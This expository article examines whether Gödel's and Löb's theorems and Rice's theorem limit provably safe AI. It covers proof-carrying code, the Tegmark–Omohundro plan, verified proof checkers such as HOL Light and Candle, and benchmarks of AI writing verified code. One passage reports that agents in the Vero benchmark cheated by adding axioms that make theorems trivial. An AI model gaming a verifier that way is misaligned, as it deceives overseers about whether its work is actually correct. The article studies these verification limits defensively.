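# Self-reference and the limits of formal guarantees in provably safe AI

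## What a formal proof guarantees, and what Gödel and Löb rule out

Provably safe AI is a family of research proposals under which a powerful AI system may act only after a computer has checked a mathematical proof that the action is safe. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, proposed a version in which code carries its own proof. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave a more general design with three parts. The specification formally defines what counts as safe. The world model describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The verifier produces or checks the guarantee that the system meets its specification in the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues also discuss having language models write world models as programs, AI systems draft specifications for people to audit, and AI provers do much of the verification.

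The proposals face an objection from mathematical logic. In 1931 Kurt Gödel proved that a consistent formal system of ordinary strength cannot prove its own consistency. Some critics take this and related results by Alan Turing and others to mean that nobody could prove a capable AI safe. *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI* (2026) uses Gödel's and Turing's results to conclude that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave unpredictably. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) claims that even if someone could construct a safe system, "proving it as such would still be impossible". The objection is strongest when AI also writes the verifier, because the guarantee then depends on a system's reasoning about itself or something very similar. The objection's force depends on what the theorems exclude, which is a good deal less than their reputation suggests.

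### Formal systems and proof checkers

A formal system is a fixed set of axioms and inference rules whose proofs a program can check. The standard example is Peano Arithmetic. Its axioms cover zero, the step from one number to the next, addition and multiplication, and they include induction: if a statement holds for 0, and holds for n + 1 whenever it holds for n, then it holds for every number. A proof is a finite list of formulas, each of which is either an axiom or the result of applying an inference rule to earlier formulas. The last formula is the theorem. Logicians say that a system "proves" a statement when a proof of it exists, whether or not anyone has found it.

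A proof checker goes through a formal proof line by line, checking whether each formula is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a rule of inference. Under the most common rule, modus ponens, a line B is allowed if A and "if A then B" both appear above it. Peano Arithmetic has infinitely many axioms, since induction gives one for every formula, but recognising them is a routine mechanical task, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems*. Because the proof is finite and each check takes finitely many steps, the checker always finishes and either accepts or rejects the proof. The procedure does not depend on what the formulas mean or who wrote the proof.

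Finding a proof is much harder than checking one. A program can go through all possible strings in order of length and check each one. If a proof exists, the program will eventually find it. If none exists, the program will run forever, and the user will never learn that it is time to give up. Dalrymple and colleagues compare finding a proof to finding a needle in a haystack, and checking one to recognising the needle once found. They estimate that a simple checker takes a few hundred lines of human-written code. This makes it attractive to have AI search for proofs, because people then need to understand only the checker.

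An accepted proof guarantees that the theorem follows from the axioms. Whether the theorem is true depends on the system. A system is consistent if it never proves both a statement and its negation. It is sound if it proves only statements that are true under the intended meaning. Soundness implies consistency, since a statement and its negation cannot both be true. An inconsistent system is useless for safety because, in ordinary logic, everything follows from a contradiction, so its checker would accept a proof that any given action is safe.

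A consistent system can still be unsound, and how much this matters depends on the form of the safety claim. Suppose a system with basic arithmetic proves that a certain program never enters an unsafe state. If the claim were false, the program would enter such a state at some particular step, and the system could prove this by working through the run up to that step. The system would then be inconsistent. So consistency is enough to rule out false theorems of the form "this never happens". It is not enough for claims such as "the shutdown routine eventually finishes", which no finite part of a run can refute. Gödel's second theorem gives an example of a consistent system that proves a false claim of this kind.

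### Gödel's two theorems

The first incompleteness theorem is that every consistent formal system containing a modest amount of arithmetic has a statement in its own language that it neither proves nor refutes. The seven axioms of Robinson arithmetic, which covers addition and multiplication but has no induction, are enough. Gödel assumed slightly more than consistency, and J. Barkley Rosser removed the extra assumption in 1936. Some useful systems fall outside the theorem. The arithmetic of addition alone is complete, and so, as Alfred Tarski showed, is the arithmetic of the real numbers. But the theorem applies to any consistent system that can describe arbitrary computer programs.

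Gödel's argument starts from the fact that formulas and proofs are strings, which one can code as numbers. "x is a proof in F of y" then becomes a statement about numbers, and because proof checking is mechanical, F can settle every instance of it. Write Prov(y) for "some x is a proof in F of y". The other ingredient is the fixed-point lemma, also called the diagonalization lemma: for any property that F can express, one can mechanically construct a sentence D such that F proves that D is true if and only if D has the property. Applied to the property of being unprovable, the lemma yields a sentence G for which F proves

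G ↔ ¬Prov(G).

Suppose F proved G. Then a proof of G would exist, and F would also prove Prov(G). Since F proves that G is equivalent to ¬Prov(G), it would then prove ¬G as well. So if F is consistent, it does not prove G, and by the same equivalence G is true.

The theorem shows only that G is unprovable *in F*. If we add G to F as an axiom, the new system proves G in one line but still has an unprovable sentence of its own.

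Let Con(F) be the arithmetical statement that no proof in F ends in 0 = 1. The second incompleteness theorem shows that if F is consistent, F does not prove Con(F). The usual proofs assume that F contains somewhat more arithmetic than the first theorem requires, and that Con(F) uses the natural formula for provability. F can prove a "consistency" statement built from Rosser's artificial variant of that formula, but this statement is of no use to anyone with doubts about F. The theorem does not rule out consistency proofs that use methods outside F. Gerhard Gentzen gave one for Peano Arithmetic in 1936, using a form of induction along an ordering longer than the natural numbers. Peano Arithmetic cannot prove that this form of induction is valid, so a reader of Gentzen's proof has to accept the induction on other grounds.

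The promised example is PA*, which is Peano Arithmetic (PA) plus the axiom "PA is inconsistent". PA does not prove its own consistency, so the new axiom contradicts nothing in PA, and PA* is consistent. But PA* is unsound. If a program goes through the proofs of PA one by one and stops when it finds a contradiction, PA* proves that the program eventually stops, when in fact it never does. A checker for PA* would therefore certify a shutdown routine that first waits for this search to finish, even though the routine would never shut anything down. A relative consistency proof, which shows that one system is consistent provided another is, would not reveal the problem, because PA* is consistent provided PA is.

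### Löb's theorem

In 1952 the logician Leon Henkin asked about the mirror image of Gödel's sentence. If a sentence is equivalent to its own *provability*, is it provable? The answer, yes, came from Löb (1955), in *Solution of a Problem of Leon Henkin*, as a corollary of something more general that the paper's referee had suggested. (The referee was Henkin.)

Let T be a formal system of ordinary strength, and write □P for "P is provable in T". Löb's theorem is that if T proves □P → P, then T already proves P. The formula □P → P means that if P is provable in T, then P is true. T therefore proves this formula only for those P that it proves anyway, not for every P as one might expect.

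The proof relies on three facts about provability, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Provability Logic* lists as Löb's conditions:

- D1: if T proves A, then T proves □A.
- D2: T proves □(A → B) → (□A → □B).
- D3: T proves □A → □□A.

D1 holds because T can confirm any given proof. D2 holds because a proof of A and a proof of A → B combine into a proof of B by modus ponens. D3 holds because the argument for D1 can be carried out inside T. Now assume that T proves □P → P. T then proves P as follows.

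1. By the fixed-point lemma there is a sentence L such that T proves L ↔ (□L → P).
2. In particular T proves L → (□L → P), so by D1 T proves □(L → (□L → P)).
3. Applying D2 twice, T proves □L → (□□L → □P).
4. By D3, T proves □L → □□L. Together with step 3 this gives □L → □P.
5. The assumption was □P → P, so T proves □L → P.
6. But □L → P is the right-hand side of the equivalence in step 1. So T proves L.
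7. By D1, T proves □L.
8. From □L and step 5, T proves P.

Löb's paper ends with a version of the argument in plain English. Let B be the sentence "If this sentence is true, then so is A", where A can be anything. Suppose B is true. Then A is true. This shows that if B is true, so is A, which is what B says, so B is true and therefore A is true. In English this is a paradox, since the same argument proves any sentence. The formal version replaces truth with provability, and the step from "provable" back to "true" then requires the assumption □P → P. The result is a theorem instead of a paradox: if the system proves □P → P, it also proves P.

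The second incompleteness theorem follows from Löb's theorem. Let P be the contradiction 0 = 1. Then □P → P is equivalent to ¬□P, the statement that T does not prove 0 = 1, which is Con(T). By Löb's theorem, if T proves Con(T), then T proves 0 = 1. A consistent T therefore does not prove Con(T).

For a proof-gated AI, let P be "this action is safe". When the checker accepts a proof of P and an operator allows the action, the operator is inferring P from □P. T cannot prove that this inference holds for actions in general, so the operator has to trust T, as mathematicians do when they believe one of its theorems. This is a modest assumption while people choose T and keep it fixed, but a serious one for an agent that must approve a successor whose proofs it has not yet seen.

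### Adding trust as an axiom

If T cannot prove □P → P, one can try adding it as an axiom. The reflection principle for T is the formal statement that whatever T proves is true. T cannot express this in a single sentence because, as Tarski showed, no consistent system of this kind can define truth for its own language. The principle is therefore a scheme, with one axiom □P → P for every sentence P.

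Let T₁ be T with all these axioms added. T₁ is stronger than T and proves Con(T). But T₁ has its own notion of provability, □₁, and by Löb's theorem it proves □₁P → P only when it already proves P. Adding reflection for T₁ gives T₂, which proves Con(T₁) but has the same limitation regarding its own provability. We can repeat this step indefinitely. A system can include its own reflection principle among its axioms, but then by Löb's theorem it proves every sentence, including 0 = 1.

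Each step up also requires more trust than the one before. If T is sound, then so are T₁, T₂ and the rest. But if T is only consistent, even T₁ can be inconsistent. For example, PA* proves that PA is inconsistent, and since every proof in PA is also a proof in PA*, it proves that PA* is inconsistent too. With reflection added, 0 = 1 follows from "PA* proves 0 = 1". The system, which had been wrong about only a few programs, is now inconsistent and proves every safety claim that can be stated in its language.

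### Every program and this program

Critics of provable safety rely at least as much on computability theory as on Gödel. Turing showed in 1936 that no algorithm decides, for every program and every input, whether the program eventually halts. Suppose a program H could do this. We could then write a program D that takes the text of a program p and uses H to determine whether p halts when given its own text. D loops forever if p halts and stops if p does not. Given its own text, D would halt if and only if it did not halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

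H. G. Rice extended the result in 1953 to every non-trivial property of what a program computes. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. The toy safety property "never prints 1" illustrates the argument. For any program M, we can write a new program that runs M with its output suppressed and then prints 1. The new program prints 1 exactly when M halts, so an algorithm that decided the safety property for every program would also decide halting. Rice's theorem does not cover properties of a program's text. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives the example of whether a machine's description has at most 100 states, which an algorithm can decide.

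Now consider this program:

```
while True:
    print("0")
```

The program never prints 1, as we can prove by induction on the number of steps. The condition in the first line always holds, and the second line prints 0 and returns control to the first, so no other instruction is ever reached. A very weak system of arithmetic is enough for this proof. Rice's theorem doesn't rule out such proofs, because it shows only that no single method gives the right answer for *every* program, which leaves open whether a particular program has a proof.

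The two claims are easy to confuse. *Gödel, Löb, and the formal limits of self-referential AI*, an online research note, states that no verifier can tell whether "a given AI program" will at some point do something unsafe. This is true if "a given" means any program that anyone might submit, but false if it means a particular one. The note also recommends verifiers that are sound but incomplete, so its author probably meant the first. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two claims. It uses Rice's theorem to show that no method can sort arbitrary AI models into aligned and misaligned, but it also describes infinitely many provably aligned models, which engineers could assemble from components with proofs of their own. The proposals for provably safe AI don't require anyone to judge an arbitrary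 program. The AI searches for a program together with a proof, and discards candidates for which it finds no proof.

Some of the discarded programs will be safe. Here is one:

```
for s in all_strings():
    if proves_contradiction(s): print("1")
```

The function in the first line lists every finite string in order of length. The function in the second line checks whether s is a proof of 0 = 1 in T. If T is consistent, the program never prints 1 and is as safe as the first program. But "this program never prints 1" is equivalent to Con(T), which T₁ proves and T does not.

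Choosing a better T cannot eliminate all such cases, because every consistent T with basic arithmetic leaves some safe programs without a proof. Suppose such a T proved every true claim of the form "program q never prints 1". Then an algorithm could determine whether any given q ever prints 1 by running q and, in parallel, searching T for a proof that it never does. One of the two would always succeed, but no algorithm can decide this question for every q.

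### Refusing safe things and accepting unsafe things

Gumbau Mezquita applies this to AI, arguing that a verifier that works in a fixed formal system will be either incomplete, and miss some real guarantees, or inconsistent, and issue false certificates. That is correct, but the designer can choose between the two, and incompleteness is much safer because it means sometimes refusing a safe action rather than approving dangerous ones.

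Incompleteness causes some false refusals, and a stronger proof system reduces them. A Goodstein sequence starts from a number written in powers of 2, with the exponents also written in powers of 2. The first step changes every 2 to a 3 and subtracts 1, the next changes every 3 to a 4 and subtracts 1, and so on. The numbers can grow enormously, but every such sequence eventually reaches 0. Reuben Goodstein proved this in 1944, and in 1982 Laurie Kirby and Jeff Paris showed that it cannot be proved in Peano Arithmetic. A checker for Peano Arithmetic would therefore be unable to certify that a program computing these sequences always finishes, while a checker for standard set theory could. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, standard set theory is more than sufficient for all ordinary mathematics. That is some reason to expect refusals due to incompleteness to be rare compared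 with refusals because nobody found a proof in time. However, a contrived program, like the one that searches T for a contradiction, can always force a refusal due to incompleteness.

False acceptance has other causes. The system may be unsound, like PA*. The checker may be faulty and pass a list of formulas that is not a proof. The specification may be wrong. For example, it may forbid the AI to open a valve but not to instruct another machine to open it. The world model may also be inaccurate. Incompleteness causes none of these problems. A sound system proves no false statements, even if it leaves some truths unprovable, so a correct checker for it accepts no false theorem, however clever the AI that wrote the proof.

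Gödel's second theorem and Löb's theorem limit how anyone could know that the system T is sound. T cannot prove its own soundness, and a stronger system that proves it must itself be trusted. The trusted base, meaning everything a guarantee depends on but does not prove, therefore always includes the soundness of some system. It also includes the checker and the specification unless someone proves them correct separately, and any such proof needs its own checker and specification.

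## The Tegmark–Omohundro plan: AI writes the proof, humans write the checker

The simplest way to handle the trusted base is to keep AI out of it. Under Tegmark and Omohundro's 2023 plan, "AI is allowed to write the code and proof, but not the proof-checker." They divide the work into four steps: discovering the algorithms and knowledge that a task needs, writing the specification, writing code that meets it, and proving that the code meets it. AI handles every step except writing the specification, which people do with AI helping them notice what they have left out.

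People would generally run ordinary code rather than a neural network, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. A network would first learn the task. Then either it would write what it had learned as code, or another AI would extract the algorithm from its weights. Tegmark and Omohundro call this part of the plan controversial. They concede that the first route may require a network that is already an artificial general intelligence (AGI), since it must turn all its own knowledge into code, and some researchers think that by then it will be too late.

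The plan also covers hardware, because a rule about code does little if anyone can run unproved code on an ordinary chip. A compliant GPU, the kind of chip that runs most AI, would run a program only with a checked proof that it meets the chip's specification. "Provable contracts" extend this to physical actions. For example, secure hardware inside a DNA synthesis machine would check each request against a formal rule before the machine acted. "Provable meta-contracts" restrict how people create or change other contracts, for instance by requiring a set voting procedure for updates. Tegmark and Omohundro apply the plan to a scenario from a Center for AI Safety report, in which terrorists use an AGI to design a virus, hire a laboratory to make it and spread it with drones. The design software, the GPUs, the synthesis machine and the drones would each require a proof of safety, so the attack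 could fail at any of these points.

In this plan, AI writes the proofs because they are much harder to find than to check. The number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. With an alphabet of two symbols there are about 10³⁰ strings of length 100, and a blind search might have to go through most of them. If the problem can be split into two strings of length 50, searched for separately, the search takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ attempts. Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to find such splits, as good programmers do when they reason about one function at a time. Their example of a simple checker is a verifier for Metamath, a language for formal proofs. The verifier is about 300 lines of Python, runs in time proportional to the length of the proof, and can check any proof in ZFC, the standard set theory. A person can read the verifier in an hour or two, even if no one could ever read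 the proofs it checks.

Tegmark and Omohundro also write that no system, however intelligent, can prove a mathematical falsehood. That is true if ZFC is sound, the 300-line checker is correct, and the Python interpreter and chip run it correctly.

### Proof-carrying code

The idea of shipping code with a proof predates the worry about AGI. In *Proof-Carrying Code*, Necula (1997) wanted an operating system to run machine code from an untrusted source at full speed, without monitoring it. The consumer is the system that runs the code, and the producer is whoever supplies it.

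The consumer first publishes a safety policy that lists the permitted operations and their conditions, such as which memory addresses a program may read. The policy also states what the program can assume when it starts and what it must guarantee when it finishes. A tool called a verification-condition generator mechanically derives a logical formula, the verification condition, from the policy and the program. If the formula is true, the program obeys the policy. The producer proves the formula and sends the proof with the code. The consumer derives the formula again, so that the producer cannot substitute an easier one, and checks the proof. After that, the code can run any number of times without further checks.

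The consumer does not need to know who produced the code. If somebody alters the code or the proof on the way, either the check fails or the altered program is still safe. Necula tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select network traffic inside an operating system's kernel. Handwritten filters with proofs ran ten times faster than equivalent filters in the interpreted language that systems normally used for safety. The method is attractive for code from an AI for the same reason as for code from a stranger on the network, because the guarantee does not depend on the producer's intentions.

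### A controller with a proof

Suppose that x is the percentage by which a valve is open, and that a controller repeatedly receives an integer d and runs this line:

```
x = min(x + d, 100)
```

The safety policy requires x to stay between 0 and 100. It also states that x starts at 0 and that d is never negative. The program runs in a loop, so the producer has to supply an invariant, a statement that holds every time the loop comes round. Finding invariants is often the hardest part of the work, but here the policy's own requirement will do. The verification condition has two parts:

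1. 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 100.
2. For all integers x and d, if 0 ≤ x ≤ 100 and d ≥ 0, then 0 ≤ min(x + d, 100) ≤ 100.

The first part shows that x starts in range, and the second shows that an update never takes x out of range. By induction, x stays in range forever. The second part requires 0 ≤ min(x + d, 100) ≤ 100. The upper bound holds because the minimum of two numbers is no greater than either. The lower bound holds because x and d are at least 0, so x + d is too, and the minimum is either x + d or 100. A formal proof spells this out in smaller steps, and the checker compares each step with the rules.

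If the policy allowed negative d, the second part would be false. With x = 5 and d = −10, the controller would set x to −5. A sound system has no proof of a false formula, so the consumer would reject the controller. The AI would then have to offer another controller, such as max(0, min(x + d, 100)), which is safe for every integer d.

The generator can also go wrong more subtly, by producing a formula about a different machine from the one that runs the controller. The proof is about mathematical integers, but a chip that stores signed numbers in 8 bits can only represent −128 to 127. On such a chip, 100 + 100 typically comes out as −56, so the controller sets x to −56 even though every line of the proof is correct.

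| Part | Who supplies it | What an error could do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | People | The valve may be dangerous above 80, or d may turn out to be negative |
| Verification-condition generator | People | The formula may describe the wrong machine, as with 8-bit addition |
| Code and proof | AI | Nothing unsafe under the policy: the checker rejects a faulty proof |
| Checker and its logic | People | The checker may accept a "proof" of a false formula |
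| Hardware | Manufacturers | The chip may do something other than what the code specifies |

The AI does by far the most work, and its row is the only one where a mistake cannot break the guarantee.

### Who verifies the verifier

The generator is the weak spot in this arrangement. According to Appel's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* (2001), one implementation had 23,000 lines of C, and a bug in any of them could lead the consumer to check a proof of the wrong formula. Proving the whole generator correct by machine would be "a daunting task", so Appel removed the generator.

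His version defines the processor inside the logic. A machine state consists of the contents of the registers and memory, and a "step relation" describes how each instruction turns one state into the next. The policy then removes the steps it forbids. For the valve, it would remove any step that stores a number outside 0 to 100 at the valve's address. The real chip could still execute that instruction, but in the logic the state before it has no successor. A program is safe if every state it can reach has a successor, and the producer must prove this about the machine code. The definition of the processor includes how it actually adds, so the proof would fail and reveal the 8-bit problem before the program ran.

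The remaining trusted base consists of a general-purpose logic with some axioms of arithmetic, a checker for that logic, the definition of the processor, and the policy. Defining a large part of the instruction set of the Sparc, a processor of the time, took about 1,600 lines. This approach required much more proof. Appel and his colleagues had already written some 30,000 lines of machine-checked proofs, which was a heavy burden in 2001, but the trade-off is much better if AI writes them.

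Someone can still ask whether the checker itself has been proved sound. According to the web page for Princeton University's *Foundational Proof-Carrying Code* project, which addresses this question, the group built the smallest and simplest checker it could, using the most trustworthy published algorithms. People then read the program and decide whether to believe it.

### Where self-reference could enter

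Tegmark and Omohundro stop at the same point, which is why the incompleteness theorems have so little effect on their plan. The formulas in the valve example are about x and d, not the checker or the consistency of ZFC, so Gödel's second theorem does not prevent anyone from proving them. People still have to trust ZFC and the checker, but neither has to prove its own soundness, and people can have reasons for that trust other than proofs in ZFC.

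Self-reference could come in through the operating system. The plan calls for operating systems that are themselves proof-carrying code and that run only proof-carrying code. One could write the specification of such a system in two ways:

- The system starts a program only after the checker has accepted a proof that the program is safe.
- The system never starts an unsafe program.

ZFC can prove the first specification, that the operating system follows a mechanical procedure. But if people may submit proofs of any length, ZFC cannot prove the second, that the system never starts an unsafe program, which is what users want. Take some program h that ZFC proves to be unsafe. If ZFC proved the second specification, it would also prove that no acceptable proof of h's safety exists. An inconsistent system proves everything, including that h is safe, so ZFC would have proved its own consistency.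 By Gödel's theorem, it can do that only if it is inconsistent. The designers can therefore prove the first specification, but they must trust ZFC to get from there to the second.

A meta-contract could raise the same problem if it let a new checker replace the old one once the old one had accepted a proof that the new one is sound. Löb's theorem would be an obstacle to such a rule, at least if the new checker accepts everything the old one does. A rule that a contract changes only after a majority vote would not raise the problem. The 2023 plan does not need checkers to approve their replacements, since people write the checkers and can judge a replacement as they judged the original.

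### The argument from completeness

Tegmark and Omohundro also use another of Gödel's theorems, the completeness theorem, to argue that proof is probably the only way to avoid disaster. The theorem shows that any statement that is true in every model of some axioms (every mathematical structure in which the axioms hold) has a proof from those axioms. They add that computers have only finitely many states, so if a safety property has no proof, "there must be a way to violate it", and a sufficiently powerful AGI may well find it.

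The theorem does not support this on its own. If a property has no proof, completeness implies that it fails in *some* model of the axioms, which need not be the one the engineers had in mind. An example is the earlier program that goes through all strings and prints 1 if it finds a proof of a contradiction in the system T. If T is consistent, the program never prints 1, but T does not prove this. By completeness, T has a model in which the program does print 1. That model contains the ordinary numbers and extra "numbers" larger than all of them, and the program prints 1 at a step numbered by one of the extras. An actual run never reaches such a step, so an attacker cannot violate the safety property even though T does not prove it.

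The remark about finite computers is a better argument, because the program above needs unlimited memory, which no real machine has. If a machine has a fixed amount of memory and a complete description, we can list every state it can reach from the start under every possible input. If the list includes an unsafe state, the path to that state is an attack; otherwise, the list is a proof of safety. So such a machine always has either a proof of safety or a violation, and we can show this without the completeness theorem.

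In practice the list is useless for all but tiny machines. A memory of just 300 bits has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ states, while the observable universe has roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Many machines have a much shorter proof. If x and d are 64-bit numbers, the valve controller has far too many cases to list, but a few lines of algebra cover them all. However, nothing guarantees that a short proof exists. If every safe finite machine had one, the complexity classes NP and PSPACE would be equal, and most complexity theorists believe they differ. An engineer's failure to find a proof is therefore weak evidence that a machine has a flaw.

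A finite description also leaves out whatever the attacker does to the machine from outside. In *Provably Safe AI*, a talk given a few months after the paper, Tegmark (2023) said "provable" means that the laws of physics make the harm impossible. A proof can show this only for a formal description of the hardware and its surroundings, and that description may be wrong. This is the problem of world models. The 2023 paper lists provable tamper detection and provably valid sensors among its open challenges.

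The argument is best read as advice to engineers. Elsewhere in the paper, Tegmark and Omohundro write only that malicious AGIs will "very likely" find the vulnerabilities of a system that has no safety proof. Someone defending against a much cleverer attacker learns little from failing to find an attack. But the defender chooses what to build, and can stick to designs whose safety has a proof short enough to find, even if they are slower or less capable. This is good advice, and neither of Gödel's incompleteness theorems counts against it. The argument does not establish that unproved systems are unsafe. Nor does it establish that enough useful systems have safety proofs that can be found, which depends largely on how good AI is at finding them.

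### How well AI writes verified code

In 2025, language models were good at short exercises in the easiest language tested. In *A benchmark for vericoding*, Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), including Tegmark, gave models formal specifications and asked for both code and proof, a task they call vericoding. Together, nine models solved 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, three languages for verified programming, counting a task as solved if any one model succeeded. The best single model solved 67.5% in Dafny, 30.9% in Verus and 17.9% in Lean. Most solutions needed fewer than 100 lines. When Bursuc and colleagues inspected a sample of the successes by hand, they found that about 9% had specifications that were too weak and another 15% had poor translations of the original specifications.

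The languages also differ in what a user has to trust. Lean has a small kernel that checks every step of a proof. Dafny and Verus hand their verification conditions to an automatic solver, a large program whose answers the user normally takes on trust. Tegmark (2025), in *Provably Safe AI*, a talk with the same title as the earlier one, reassured the audience that 300 lines of Python are enough to check a proof and then cited the 82%. But the 300-line program checks Metamath proofs, and the 82% came from Dafny. The language with the small kernel was the one with the 27%. (A small kernel is no guarantee either, as Lean's failure in 2026 showed.)

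The Lean figure has since risen fast. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (Yao, 2026), an MIT thesis that Tegmark supervised, used 423 of the Lean specifications from the 2025 benchmark. GPT-5 had solved 22.5% of them in 2025. GPT-5.4, used in nearly the same way and without step-by-step reasoning, solved 24.6%. Yao then let the model reason, search Lean's mathematical library and refer to its earlier attempts. It solved 60.3% with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with fifty. Most of the improvement therefore came from these changes and the repeated attempts.

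Whole programs are harder to verify, because a change in one file can break proofs in many others. In *Vero*, Ye, Lou and colleagues (2026) built 43 multi-file Lean projects from real software, with 2,705 specifications, and gave each agent 90 minutes per project. The best agent, which used GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the projects. There were ten projects that no agent completed. The unproved specifications tended to come in groups that depended on the same few missing invariants, so a little more time on each would probably not have been enough.

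In five cases in this test, an agent replaced an algorithm that was hard to verify with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications, as the advice above recommends. The graders also rejected the best agent's work for cheating on 14% of the specifications it failed to prove. An agent can cheat, for example, by adding an axiom that makes the theorem trivial. The kernel will accept the resulting proof because it does follow from the axioms, so Ye and colleagues had to keep a list of permitted axioms and use other safeguards. Those safeguards are also part of the trusted base, which is therefore larger than the kernel.

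By November 2026, agents were working on important verified software such as CompCert, a C compiler with a machine-checked proof that the compiled program behaves as the source code requires. *CompCert4Lean* (2026) describes how one expert, directing many agents in parallel, moved CompCert's verified core from the proof assistant Rocq to Lean in about six weeks. This was easier than verifying a compiler from scratch because the agents had existing proofs to follow. But GPT-6 Astra, a newer model than those in the *Vero* test, then spent 24 hours improving the Lean version. Programs compiled with the improved version took 11.7% less time to run than with the original, and the correctness theorem still held. The division of labour in the 2023 plan worked as intended here, with the AI changing the code and repairing the proof while the theorem stayed fixed.

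The results are weaker when AI must also decide what to prove. In *VeriBench*, another benchmark from 2026, agents must also write the theorems, and their score depends partly on whether these cover the theorems in a reference solution. The best agent scored 0.42 out of 1. The 2023 plan leaves the choice of what to prove to people, who also get it wrong. When Ye and colleagues let agents submit formal proofs that a specification was impossible to satisfy or that the reference code was faulty, they found several errors that human reviewers had missed. This method does not catch a specification that can be satisfied but does not mean what its author intended, a problem that came up in OpenAI's formalisation of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations.

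All these tests start from a specification or from existing software. Tegmark wants to go further and use the most powerful neural networks only for learning, then have them export what they know as verified code. He compares this to asking a scientist who has invented a new way to fly a rocket to write it down as a program, rather than putting the scientist at the controls. His group is helping to verify the messaging app Signal. People can say fairly precisely what Signal's code should do, but it is much less clear how to specify translating a novel or diagnosing an illness. Tegmark conjectures that the more intelligent a network is, the larger the share of its knowledge that can be extracted, but he offered no measurements of this, and vericoding scores don't measure it.

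## Candle and Milawa: proof checkers with proofs of their own correctness

Under Tegmark and Omohundro's plan, people decide whether to trust the proof checker by reading it. They may not be able to do that if AI writes the checker, as it did with Con-leche, a checker for Lean proofs. The obvious alternative is a proof that the checker is correct. Computer scientists have produced such proofs for several proof assistants, which are programs for writing and checking formal proofs.

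A correctness proof for a proof checker has to show that the checker's logic is consistent and that the program implements that logic. Gödel's second theorem is an obstacle only to proving consistency, since the program is ordinary software. Most of the bugs are in the program, so a proof that assumes the logic is consistent can still be very useful.

### HOL Light

HOL Light is a small proof assistant for higher-order logic (HOL), which has variables for functions and sets as well as for individual objects. Its kernel is about 400 lines of code in the language OCaml. Harrison, in *Towards self-verification of HOL Light* (2006), used HOL Light to verify a detailed model of this kernel. If HOL is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency, so Harrison proved two similar results:

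- HOL proves that HOL *without its axiom of infinity* is consistent.
- HOL *with an extra axiom*, called I, proves that full HOL is consistent.

Both proofs construct a model, which assigns a set to every type and a member of that set to every term. Harrison showed that applying any of HOL's ten inference rules to statements that are true in the model gives another statement that is true in it, so no false statement can be proved.

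The hard part is finding a set large enough to hold the model. HOL has two basic types, truth values and "individuals", and for any two types it also has the type of functions from one to the other. The axiom of infinity states that there are infinitely many individuals. Without it, a model can have just one individual, so every type is a finite set and the whole model fits inside the natural numbers, which HOL has. With the axiom, the individuals must form an infinite set, such as the natural numbers. The functions from numbers to truth values then form a larger infinite set, the functions from that set to truth values form a larger one still, and so on. HOL cannot prove that any set is large enough to hold all of these, so axiom I asserts that one exists. Few mathematicians would object to axiom I, since standard set theory easily proves that such a set exists. But HOL with axiom I cannot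 prove its own consistency either.

The consistency result without the axiom of infinity covers most of what had gone wrong in practice. According to Harrison, almost all the implementation bugs in HOL systems had involved renaming variables. For example, a function might take a truth value x, ignore it, and return a fixed object, also called x, whose type is still open. HOL treats the two x's as different variables because their types differ. If a user then set the open type to "truth value", the two x's would become the same variable and the function would return its input instead of the fixed object, so the kernel has to rename one of them. A kernel that gets this wrong can derive a contradiction with or without the axiom of infinity, so the weaker consistency theorem is enough to rule out such bugs.

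Harrison's proof left out the rules for defining new constants and types, even though early versions of HOL had a faulty definition rule. It also did not cover OCaml, which at the time let programs alter strings after creating them and so did not fully protect the kernel's data.

The argument is also circular, since a bug in HOL Light could have let a false correctness proof through. Harrison had two replies, which are good reasons for confidence but not proofs. First, a bug that nobody had noticed anywhere else would have to show up in this particular proof. Second, HOL Light can export its proofs to Isabelle/HOL, a proof assistant with a similar logic but a very different design, which is unlikely to have the same bug.

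### Candle

Kumar, Arthan and colleagues added the missing definition rules in *Self-Formalisation of Higher-Order Logic* (2016). They worked in HOL4, a relative of HOL Light, and proved that whatever HOL's rules derive from some axioms is true in every model of those axioms. They call this soundness, but it is weaker than a guarantee that HOL accepts only true statements. If the axioms have no model, every statement is trivially true in all their models, so the result guarantees nothing. Because the result is limited in this way, HOL4 can prove it without contradicting Gödel's theorem.

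The consistency proof by Kumar and colleagues needs a model, so their theorem assumes that some structure satisfies Zermelo's axioms for set theory and contains an infinite set. Under this assumption, HOL is consistent and remains so whatever definitions a user adds under its rules. HOL4 cannot prove the assumption. Accepting it requires about as much trust as accepting Harrison's axiom I, but it has the advantage of appearing in the statement of every theorem that depends on it, which an axiom does not.

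Kumar and colleagues then turned the kernel's mathematical description into a program in CakeML, a language whose compiler has a correctness proof in HOL4. Abrahamsson, Myreen and colleagues (2022) extended the work to Candle, a complete interactive proof assistant designed as a clone of HOL Light. They first proved that any program built around the kernel outputs only theorems that HOL's rules can derive, as long as the program does not tamper with the kernel's data. They then proved that the part of Candle that reads and runs users' commands meets this condition. Finally, they ran the CakeML compiler inside HOL4, which produced machine code and a proof that the code behaves like the source program.

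The resulting theorem is about Candle's machine code. If the code is correctly loaded on a processor that behaves like its formal model, then every theorem that Candle outputs on a certain channel is derivable by the rules of HOL. Candle may still run out of memory and stop early.

Candle needs the special channel because its users can run their own code, which can print anything, including text that looks like a theorem. Only the kernel can write to the special channel. *A Verified Theorem Prover for Higher-Order Logic* (Abrahamsson, 2022) explains that the kernel prints each theorem with the definitions and axioms behind it. An added axiom of the kind the graders in the *Vero* test had to guard against would therefore appear in the output, although someone would still have to notice it.

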